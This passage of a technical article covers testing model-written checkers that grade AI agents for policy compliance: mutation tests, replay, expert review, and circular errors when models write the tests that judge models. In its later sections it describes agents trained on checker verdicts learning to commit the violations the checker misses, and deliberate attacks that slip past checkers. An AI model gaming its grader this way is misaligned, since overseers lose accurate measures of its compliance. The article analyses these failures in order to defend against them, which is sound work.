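Omitted clauses were the largest remaining problem in retail. The compiler drew candidates from only eight of the retail policy's 12 sections, though some of the others may contain nothing to check. Of the 40 violations that the live gate let through, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiled rules left out. One restricts which card may receive a refund, and the other prevents a customer from exchanging an item for the identical item. The handwritten rules also covered both clauses incompletely at first. Yu and colleagues found this by having a model judge review 160 calls and checking each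 disagreement against the record. After they corrected the handwritten rules, the gated agent's measured violation rate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although its behaviour had not changed.

### What carries over to grading

NOMOS rules block calls, and some of their faults have different effects in a grader. The login rule would fail nearly every run, and a rule that requires confirmation for read-only tools would fail agents for checking a flight's status. The effect of a missing argument depends on the code. A requirement that can never be met fails every run it applies to, a prohibition with no value to check passes every run, and a Python checker may crash.

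An overly strict rule does more harm in a grader than in a gate. If a gate refuses a call unnecessarily, the agent can ask the customer a few extra questions and continue, but a grader fails a run that is already finished. For example, the airline policy requires the user's explicit confirmation before any change to the booking database. If this is read as requiring a separate "yes" for each change, the agent without a gate broke the encoded rules in 66.3% of its data-changing calls. If one "yes" can cover a group of changes that the agent announced together, the figure is 36.8%. A grader that uses the stricter reading may therefore almost double an agent's violation rate.

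The NOMOS counts also leave out errors in follow-up duties such as the email clause, because a gate can't enforce those.

### The test procedure: static checks first

The tests that follow are in order of cost, so that a person's time goes only to checkers that have survived the cheap ones. The first takes no runs at all. For each rule, software confirms that:

- every tool and argument exists in the tool descriptions;
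- at least one tool can satisfy the requirement;
- the rule doesn't cover the tool that satisfies it;
- every clause in the coverage table has a check or is marked as unsupported.

Automated Reasoning checks, the AWS product that An and colleagues describe, adds a "linter", a program that searches the translated policy for suspicious patterns: variables that no rule uses, rules that contradict each other, and groups of rules with no connection to the rest. In the shop's translated policy, an unused variable called on_fraud_list would suggest that the translator created a variable for the fraud-list requirement but never wrote the rule.

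Checks on single rules can miss conflicts between rules. Suppose one rule requires an order lookup before the identity check, and another requires the identity check before any order lookup. An agent can satisfy either rule alone, but together they fail every agent that looks up an order or checks identity. The deadlock check in NOMOS misses such conflicts because it examines one rule at a time. Running the whole checker on a single run that complies with the written policy would reveal the problem.

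### Three runs for each clause

Each clause needs a run that complies, a run that violates it, and a run that complies by a different route. The shop could use these nine:

| Clause | Compliant | Violating | Compliant by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent verifies the customer, then refunds $150 | The identity check returns "no match", and the agent refunds $150 anyway | The first check returns "no match", a second succeeds, and the agent then refunds |
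| Approval | A supervisor approves the order, and the agent refunds $260 | The approval is for a different order | The agent requests approval before verifying the customer |
| Email | The confirmation follows the refund immediately | The agent sends no confirmation | The agent answers another question before sending the confirmation |

Each run follows the whole policy except for the stated violation. The last column helps catch checkers that accept only one sequence, like the one that rejected every valid solution because of a permitted look-up. Someone other than the translator should choose these alternative routes, to avoid the confirmatory self-testing described in the previous section.

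*AgentPolicyForge* builds paired cases in a similar way, on a larger scale. Its software starts from a rule and a simulated environment, then plans one request that should lead to a compliant call and another that should lead to a call that breaks the rule. Every violating call in its test set uses a permitted tool, so a checker can't succeed by recognising forbidden tool names and has to examine the arguments, the data or the circumstances. The label depends on the call the agent made, because the agent may not respond to a request as planned.

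Planned test cases also need checking. Of 6,603 plans, 5,655 allowed a valid call of the intended kind, so about one in seven was unusable. If the record lacks the evidence to decide a case, the paper's rule checker returns "unknown", and the researchers leave the case out of the test set. In a blind review of 100 finished test cases, reviewers agreed with 98% of the labels.

### Changing the checker on purpose

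A tester can find out whether the test runs would reveal a mistake by making a small deliberate change to the checker, called a mutation, and grading all the runs again. If no verdict changes, the tests can't distinguish the original checker from the altered one. Yin and colleagues used this method to test the attempts in VerifierBench.

Applied to the Python function in the section on model-written code, mutation shows how little the report's original three runs test:

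| Change to the function | Do the original three runs reveal it? | Run that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the identity check | No | Refund after "no match" |
| Treat any result of verify_identity as success | No | Refund after "no match" |
| Delete the approval check | No | Approval for a different order |
| Accept an approval for any order | No | Approval for a different order |
| Raise the limit from $200 to $2,000 | No | Approval for a different order |
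| Ignore unsent emails | No | Refund without a confirmation |
| Compare single refunds, instead of the total, with $200 | No | Two unapproved $150 refunds on one order |
| Replace "more than $200" with "$200 or more" | No | An unapproved refund of exactly $200 |

The original violating run breaks both the identity clause and the approval clause. If either check is deleted, the other still fails the run and the verdict stays the same, so each violating run should break only one clause. The nine runs above reveal the first six changes. The last two need extra runs, and both concern details that a policy owner may not have thought about.

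Some mutations cannot change any verdict. For instance, swapping the order of the identity and approval checks only affects which violation the function finds first. A person has to recognise and discard such mutations. Software can generate the mutations, and for a checker of this size the whole process takes at most a few minutes of computing.

### Replay on recorded runs

Recorded runs can include situations that nobody thought of when constructing test runs. The shop can run the finished checker over a month of past conversations and count, for each clause, how often it applied and how often it failed. A clause that never applied may have a misspelt trigger. A clause that failed nearly every time is either mistranslated or routinely ignored, and reading a few of the conversations usually shows which.

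A high failure rate does not prove a fault in the translation. In the airline domain, NOMOS's confirmation rule, which takes the stricter reading of the policy, would have refused five of the six bookings in successful runs, mostly because the agents had made a second change after a single "yes". A successful run may also contain violations that the benchmark didn't grade. Replay therefore produces verdicts for a person to read, and the 90% threshold is too high for this purpose. Reading a few failures from every clause, along with a few passes in which the clause applied, is more useful.

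### Comparing repeated translations

Translating the policy again takes little work, and software can run every version on the same conversations to find where the results differ. Each difference points to a sentence that the model has translated in two ways. If one version passes two unapproved $150 refunds and another fails them, the team has learned that it needs to settle whether the $200 limit applies to each refund or to their total, without having to think of that question beforehand.

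NOMOS instead uses repeated attempts as a vote and drops any rule that most attempts did not produce. A team building a grader should read the dropped rules too, because a rule that appears in only two of five attempts may be a mistake or may be the only sign of a clause that the model usually misses.

Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, as the two matching basic economy rules showed. Automated Reasoning checks provides some figures. The product translates a chatbot's answer into logic and tests whether it follows from the translated policy. In its strictest setting, it approves an answer only if three separate translations of that answer agree. An and colleagues tested it on questions about published documents, with policy translations that nobody had reviewed, and counted 1,689 decisions:

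| Setting | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Incorrect answers approved (of 558) |
|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 |
| Three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 |

Requiring agreement prevented 17 wrong approvals but also prevented 148 right ones. The paper's claim of more than 99% soundness comes from the second row. It defines soundness as one minus the share of *all* decisions that are wrong approvals, so 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions gives 99.4%, and a program that never approved anything would score 100%.

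The strict setting rejects 98.2% of wrong answers but accepts only 14.9% of correct ones. About one in 18 of the answers it approved was wrong. An and colleagues intend this trade-off because a chatbot in their setting can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person, so a false rejection does little harm. An agent's finished run gets no second attempt, so a grader that failed 85% of compliant runs would be useless. These rates would score 13 on VerifierBench's formula, close to the weakest models on that benchmark.

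### Review by someone who knows the policy

The final test needs the policy's owner, who can say what the text was supposed to mean but probably can't read temporal logic. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a system in which such people answer questions about short example runs instead of formulas.

In ARTEMIS, a language model first splits a requirement into parts and proposes several readings of each part, in a restricted form of English that ordinary software can convert into formulas. The user checks that the parts together preserve everything in the original sentence, which can catch a dropped qualifier. ARTEMIS then searches for a short run that about half of the remaining readings allow and the other half forbid. The user says whether the run should be allowed, and the system discards every reading that conflicts with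 the answer. For the phrase "latch an autopilot pullup" in an aircraft requirement, the model proposed nine readings, and three questions were enough to choose one.

The approval clause's two open questions, about split refunds and earlier approvals, give it at least four readings. Two runs separate them:

- The agent pays two $150 refunds on one order without approval.
- The agent pays a $260 refund that a supervisor approved the day before, in another conversation.

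The policy's owner answers "allowed" or "not allowed" to each, and one reading remains.

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements for systems such as medical ventilators, aircraft and robots. No requirement took more than 11 runs, while an earlier method needed up to 93. On average, the earlier method needed 1.74 times as many runs. In this comparison, a program rather than a person answered each question according to an expert's formula, so it never misread a run or answered inconsistently.

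The researchers also added the experts' formulas to the proposed readings so that at least one was always acceptable. On its own, the model produced no acceptable formula for 14% of the requirements, even with up to 1,000 attempts at each. For those requirements, a user choosing among the model's formulas would reject them all or end up with a wrong one that happened to fit all the answers. Reviewers therefore need a way to say that none of the readings is right.

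Automated Reasoning checks also lets reviewers read the rules as English sentences, which software generates from templates. The templates can't introduce errors, as a model's paraphrase might. Reading every rule works for a short policy, but one 274-page document produced 1,467 rules. For larger policies, the product lets users write tests or have a solver generate them from the rules.

An and colleagues measured the effect of such a review on the airline refund policy with the missed exceptions. The review took several person-hours. Before it, the system approved 11 of 44 correct statements and 2 of 18 incorrect ones. Afterwards, the system approved 20 correct statements and no incorrect ones. The reviewers used some of the test statements during their work and held back only about a third. With only 18 incorrect statements, the true error rate could still be around 15%. The gain in correct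 approvals is better supported, and it came partly from decisions that only a person could make. For example, the policy offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but doesn't specify whether a passenger who took the delayed flight qualifies.

### When the policy changes

If the shop lowers the approval limit from $200 to $100, only the approval clause needs to be retranslated. If the model retranslated the whole policy, it might also change the identity and email checks, which were already tested.

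The static checks should still cover every rule, because the new rule may contradict an old one. The tester then corrects the expected verdicts for the approval clause, checks all the test runs again, and repeats the mutations on the new code. The shop also needs a run with a refund of exactly $100, because the old run at exactly $200 no longer tests the boundary.

Replay is especially useful here because the shop can predict its result. When the old and new checkers grade the same archive, the verdict should change from pass to fail on every run where a refund brought an order's total refunds above $100, but no higher than $200, without approval. Any other change is a translation error, and someone who knows the policy needs to read only the runs whose verdicts changed.

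The replayed verdicts are for testing and should not replace the agents' earlier grades. Those agents were following the old policy, so the shop should keep the old checker and record the date it stopped applying. To compare a new agent with an older one, the shop has to run both under the new policy.

A change to the tools can break a checker even if the policy stays the same. If the refund tool's "amount" argument becomes "total", a Python checker may crash and a prohibition may silently stop applying. NOMOS would miss this change because it compares arguments only during compilation, although it repeats most of its static checks each time it loads a rule file. If the shop adds a second refund tool, such as issue_store_credit, rules that name only issue_refund would not cover it, and a checker with a list of permitted tools would fail any agent that used it. After a change to the tools,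 the shop should update the vocabulary, rerun the static checks on every rule, and replay some conversations recorded since the change.

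## When models write the tests by which models are judged

Most of the tests just described need someone to say what the right verdict is. If a language model says it, the same mistake can end up on both sides of a comparison, and the comparison then finds nothing wrong. Four different circles of this kind are easy to confuse:

- Shared misreading: the translator and the graded agent misread a clause in the same way, so the agent breaks the policy and passes.
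- Self-written tests: one model writes both the checker and its tests, so the tests repeat the checker's mistakes.
- Repair towards the runs: a person or a model keeps changing the checker until it agrees with what the agent did.
- Training on the verdicts: developers reward an agent for passing, so it learns to do whatever the checker accepts.

A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. For example, having another company's model write the checker might make it less likely that the checker and the agent misread the policy in the same way, but it won't stop an agent in training from learning what the checker misses.

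### Shared misreadings in numbers

Suppose a policy has 100 clauses. The agent misreads ten and follows the other 90, so its true compliance is 90%. The translator also misreads ten. For simplicity, assume each clause has only one plausible misreading and the grade is the share of clauses the agent passes.

If the two models misread clauses independently, the translator will on average misread one of the ten clauses that the agent misread. The checker catches the other nine violations, but it also wrongly fails the agent on nine clauses that only the translator misread, so the agent passes 82 clauses. If the two models always misread the same clauses, the checker catches no violations and the agent passes all 100.

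Real models fall somewhere in between. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are independent, and 1 means that they always coincide. If both models misread a share *m* of the clauses and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

- share of the agent's misreadings that the checker misses = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *ρ*

| Correlation | Violations missed (of 10) | Clauses wrongly failed | Reported compliance (true value 90%) |
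|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 82% |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 89% |
| 0.56 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 92% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 100% |

When the checker catches fewer violations, it agrees with the agent more often, so high agreement is not evidence that the checker works. At a correlation of 0.4, the reported figure is almost exactly right, but only because the missed violations and the wrongly failed clauses nearly cancel out.

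If a clause has several plausible misreadings, the two models may misread it differently, and the checker will usually still fail the agent. So if the models' misreadings are independent, the checker misses at most a tenth of the violations in this example. More accurate models reduce the number of missed violations, but not necessarily the share of violations missed. If both models misread only 1% of clauses and their misreadings have a correlation of 0.56, the checker still misses 56% of the agent's misreadings.

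The calculation leaves out lapses, such as when an agent verifies customers correctly in most conversations but skips the step late in a long one. A checker written by the same model can catch such a lapse as well as any other checker, so shared misreadings matter most for clauses that are unclear or easy to get wrong.

### How alike models' errors are

Different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Sharing a company added only about two percentage points to that agreement, and about seven in a second, larger set of models. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared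 companies.

Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At those rates, when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time. Among six leading models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42 on average) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The errors of leading models and small open models were barely correlated (0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

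Model family made more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. The correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. With these correlations, an agent from the translator's own family would score about 91% in the 100-clause example, and an equally compliant agent from another family would score about 88%. That difference could change the order of agents in a close ranking.

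Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, observed this kind of favouritism in models acting as judges. Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

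None of these studies had models translate a policy. The closest evidence comes from programming, where several authors each turn the same written specification into code. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

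The failures clustered in a few of the specification's 15 conditions. Two of these depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs checked the size of the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle containing them. Two other conditions were ambiguous about how to measure an angle. The paper attributes most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the circle error looks more like an ordinary geometry mistake that many models make. A policy's author therefore can't prevent every shared error by writing clearly.

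The results for code differ from those for judging on whether better models fail more alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. The models' failures coincided much more often than chance would predict, especially on boundary cases such as maximum values. But the stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures than the weaker models' did. Most of the twelve were small or from 2025 or earlier, so this may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. Boundary cases also cause trouble in policies, as with a refund of exactly $200.

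### One author for the checker and its tests

A model that reads the code before writing tests tends to test what the code already does rather than what it should do. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) studied four models on 24 Java projects and found that the expected results the models wrote mainly matched the program's actual behaviour, even where it was wrong. Accuracy improved by up to 15% when developers had named the tests, probably because such names hint at the intended behaviour. Even so, 75% of the 20 approaches surveyed in *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) included the program under test in the prompt.

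*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows the consequences in a larger experiment. The researchers planted small faults in 145 past changes to three Python projects, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some test could detect. A model saw the old code and the faulty new code, wrote a test, and revised it up to six times until it passed.

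Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning that they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by doing the opposite. Even that small share overstates how well the method finds faults, because the model had tried and failed to make those tests pass within its six revisions. Ordinary test generators usually keep only tests that pass on the current code, so they discard any test that would reveal a fault already there.

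A translator has an advantage over the model in this experiment because it has the policy as well as the code. It loses that advantage if it writes the tests by reading its finished checker. Suppose the checker applies the $200 limit to each refund separately. A model that reads the code will expect two unapproved $150 refunds to pass, and its test will fail when someone later corrects the checker. ToolGuard avoids part of this problem by writing its examples before the code, although both come from the same list of rules.

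A review of the field, *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), separates the form of a test from the evidence for its expected result. A test can look precise and still expect a result that the text doesn't support. For example, a sorting test may expect records with equal keys in one particular order when the specification doesn't require that order. Similarly, a test of the shop's policy may expect an identity check before every approval request when the policy doesn't require one.

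*Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoIF, an early system for generating training data that tried to get around the problem by comparing many attempts. For each instruction that code can check, such as a length limit, a model wrote several checking functions and test cases. The system kept the functions that passed most of the tests and the tests that most of the functions passed. A model then described each remaining function in words, and the system dropped functions whose descriptions contradicted the instruction.

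Voting removes occasional mistakes, because a function with an unusual bug disagrees with the rest, but it keeps mistakes that most of the functions share. For example, if the policy's owner meant the $200 limit to apply to an order's total, but eight of ten functions and most of the tests apply it to single refunds, the vote discards the two correct functions. VerifierBench's self-tests, which only confirmed the checker's assumptions, show that tests can also miss a shared mistake when there is a single author and no vote.

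### Repairing the checker to fit the runs

Suppose the shop's agent usually issues refunds before verifying the customer's identity. The shop runs its new checker on a month of past conversations, and 180 of 200 refunds fail the identity rule. A developer thinks the rule is broken and asks a model to fix it so that normal conversations pass. The model changes "a successful identity check before the refund" to "a successful identity check somewhere in the run", and all 200 refunds now pass. The rule now matches the agent's usual behavior instead of the policy, which requires the identity check to come first.

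Replay is still a good way to find suspicious rules, but it becomes circular when the goal is a high pass rate. NOMOS reduces this risk by replaying only successful conversations. VIGIL lets the run influence its own standard earlier, when the model drafts rules from the vocabulary of the run it is about to check.

Labels can guard against bad repairs, provided they come from outside the checker and the agent. AutoPyVerifier's repairs followed such labels, but they also fitted the functions to one model's way of working. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested five sets of functions, one from each search model, on a second model's outputs. On multi-step function calls, the F1 score of every set fell, by 4 to 35 points. On competition mathematics, two of the five sets scored higher. F1 also changes with the share of right answers, which differs between the two models, so these differences only partly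 measure how well the functions transfer. They are still reason enough to test a repaired checker on an agent that had no part in the repair.

### Training on the checker's verdicts

In training, the checker's errors affect what the agent does as well as how it scores. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent on tests it writes itself. The agent explores a set of tools and then invents a task, which consists of an instruction, a checking function, a sample solution and several failed attempts. The system keeps the task only if the function accepts the solution and rejects the failures. The agent then practises on the remaining tasks, with the function's verdicts as its reward. A small Llama model trained only on tasks it made up more than doubled its success rate on two existing tool-use benchmarks.

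That result is good evidence that agents can still learn useful skills from imperfect, model-written checkers. The benchmarks' own graders produced the final scores, so the agent could not raise its score just by exploiting its own functions. The filter also removes the most common fault in VerifierBench, a checker that fails every run, because such a function would reject the sample solution. But one model wrote both the function and the solution, so they may share an assumption that the filter can't remove.

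A checker that fails every run does little harm in training. Common methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, so the agent learns nothing when every attempt gets the same reward. A partly wrong checker does more damage. If it rejects a permitted look-up of the customer's dispute history, the agent learns to stop looking, and if it misses certain violations, the agent learns to commit them.

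If an agent complies in 80 of 100 runs, and a checker accepts every compliant run and catches 95% of violations, then one of the 20 violating runs passes and the agent scores 81%. Training rewards that run as much as the 80 compliant ones. If the agent gradually replaces its other violations with the kind that passes, it will score 100% while still complying in only 80 runs. The checker will then catch none of this agent's violations, even though its code has not changed.

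A checker's rejection rate on ordinary runs is a poor guide to how well it will judge an agent trained on its verdicts, because the agent can learn to exploit a single gap that it comes across often. The deliberate attacks in VerifierBench give a better idea of what such an agent could find. Yin and colleagues found that checkers written by GPT-6-astra accepted 7.4% of the attacks on an average task, and those written by Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 13.5%.

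AgentLTL's reward is less exposed to translation errors because its constraints came from correct runs. Elkoussy and Perez used that reward to raise compliance by 17.5 points on kinds of procedure that the agent had not practised. Similarity between models can also limit what training achieves. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models, training the stronger model in each pair on the weaker one's labels, and found larger gains on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more.

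### What a fixed, readable program adds

Defenders of written checkers can fairly reply that a checker is the same program for every run, whereas a live judge makes a new judgment each time. Reviewing 100 of a live judge's verdicts therefore gives only a sample of what it will do next. But if the policy's owner reads the approval check and confirms that it compares order numbers and adds up the refunds, that one review covers the next 10,000 conversations. It also covers every agent the shop grades, including agents from the translator's own model family.

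The argument depends on someone reading the checker. An unread checker is consistent, fast and takes little compute to rerun, but there is no more reason to trust its interpretation of the policy than a judge's.

Charoosaei and colleagues simulated this neglect by accepting every generated test without review and following the projects through their later changes. Between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end. When the researchers let faults from many changes build up in one codebase, the developers' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of them. When someone corrects a fault that a test enforces, the test fails and makes the correction look like a new bug. Likewise, if a new agent is the first to read a clause correctly, a checker that nobody has read may give it a lower score, and the shop may reject the better agent.

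A team has to review the checker's code before putting it into use, including the code for clauses that every agent passes. Reviewing the code only when someone disputes a grade would miss most shared misreadings of the policy, because they produce passes and hardly anyone disputes a pass.

Careful readers still miss things, as the basic economy mistake in NOMOS's handwritten rules showed. It helps if the policy's owner decides the verdicts on a few awkward runs before seeing the code. Otherwise, a clear, well-commented function can make one reading of the clause seem like the only one.

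### Which remedy breaks which circle

| Remedy | Shared misreading | Self-written tests | Repair towards the runs | Training on the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator from another model family | Reduces it somewhat | No effect if it also writes the tests | No effect | No effect on gaps |
| Translation before any run is seen | No effect | No effect | Prevents it until someone edits the checker | No effect |
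| Tests written by people | Exposes it on the clauses and cases they test | Breaks it | Limits it | Closes the gaps they think of |
| Labelled runs held back | Exposes it if people made the labels | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it if the runs come from the trained agent |
| Separate checkers for training and evaluation | No effect if one model wrote both | No effect | No effect | Exposes it where the checkers' gaps differ |

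Changing the model family is easy, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. The correlations in *SynthAVE* suggest a moderate benefit, while those of Hossain and colleagues suggest almost none among leading models. It is better to use a second family to write a second checker and compare the two checkers' verdicts. When Nogueira and colleagues took a majority vote among five programs from different models, they got 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have brought, compared with 24% for five programs from one model. In the missile-defence experiment of Ron and colleagues, voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. A majority vote still misses errors that most of the models make.

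Agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their combined verdicts carried about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagree about many of these sentences too. Ambiguous policy clauses are similarly open to disagreement, so a team should concentrate its reading on them even when every translation agrees.

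Translating the policy before any runs are available takes no extra work and prevents the agent's habits from shaping the checker. It also makes the checker more likely to crash, because the translator has to guess what the tools return. The team can give the translator sample tool outputs, or runs from an old agent that the team no longer grades, and then freeze the checker before applying it to runs from the agents it wants to compare. If the checker later needs repair, the team should be able to point to the sentence in the policy that justifies the change.

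Having people write the tests is the most direct way to address the problem of models writing their own, and the shop needs only about a dozen short runs. These tests expose a shared misreading only if at least one run gets different results under the correct and mistaken readings. For the approval clause, a run with two refunds on one order does this.

Labelled runs can reveal misreadings that nobody thought to test, if people label them from the policy. Labels from a model judge would reintroduce the misreading that the models share. If a violation occurs in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of missing it entirely. The shop can improve its odds by selecting runs where the clause applied and the checker reported a pass, since any violations it missed will be among them. After using these runs to repair the checker, the team needs new ones to measure the result.

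When a shop trains an agent, it should also score the agent with a second checker that isn't used to compute the reward. In the example where the agent learned to exploit a gap, its training score rose from 81% to 100%. Its score on a second checker without that gap would have stayed at 80%, and the growing difference would have revealed the problem. Two checkers written by the same model may share a gap, so people or a different model should write the second one. Its tests should include attempts to cheat.

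When ambiguous wording in the policy is the cause, as with the $200 limit, a clearer sentence makes the agent and the translator less likely to make the same mistake.
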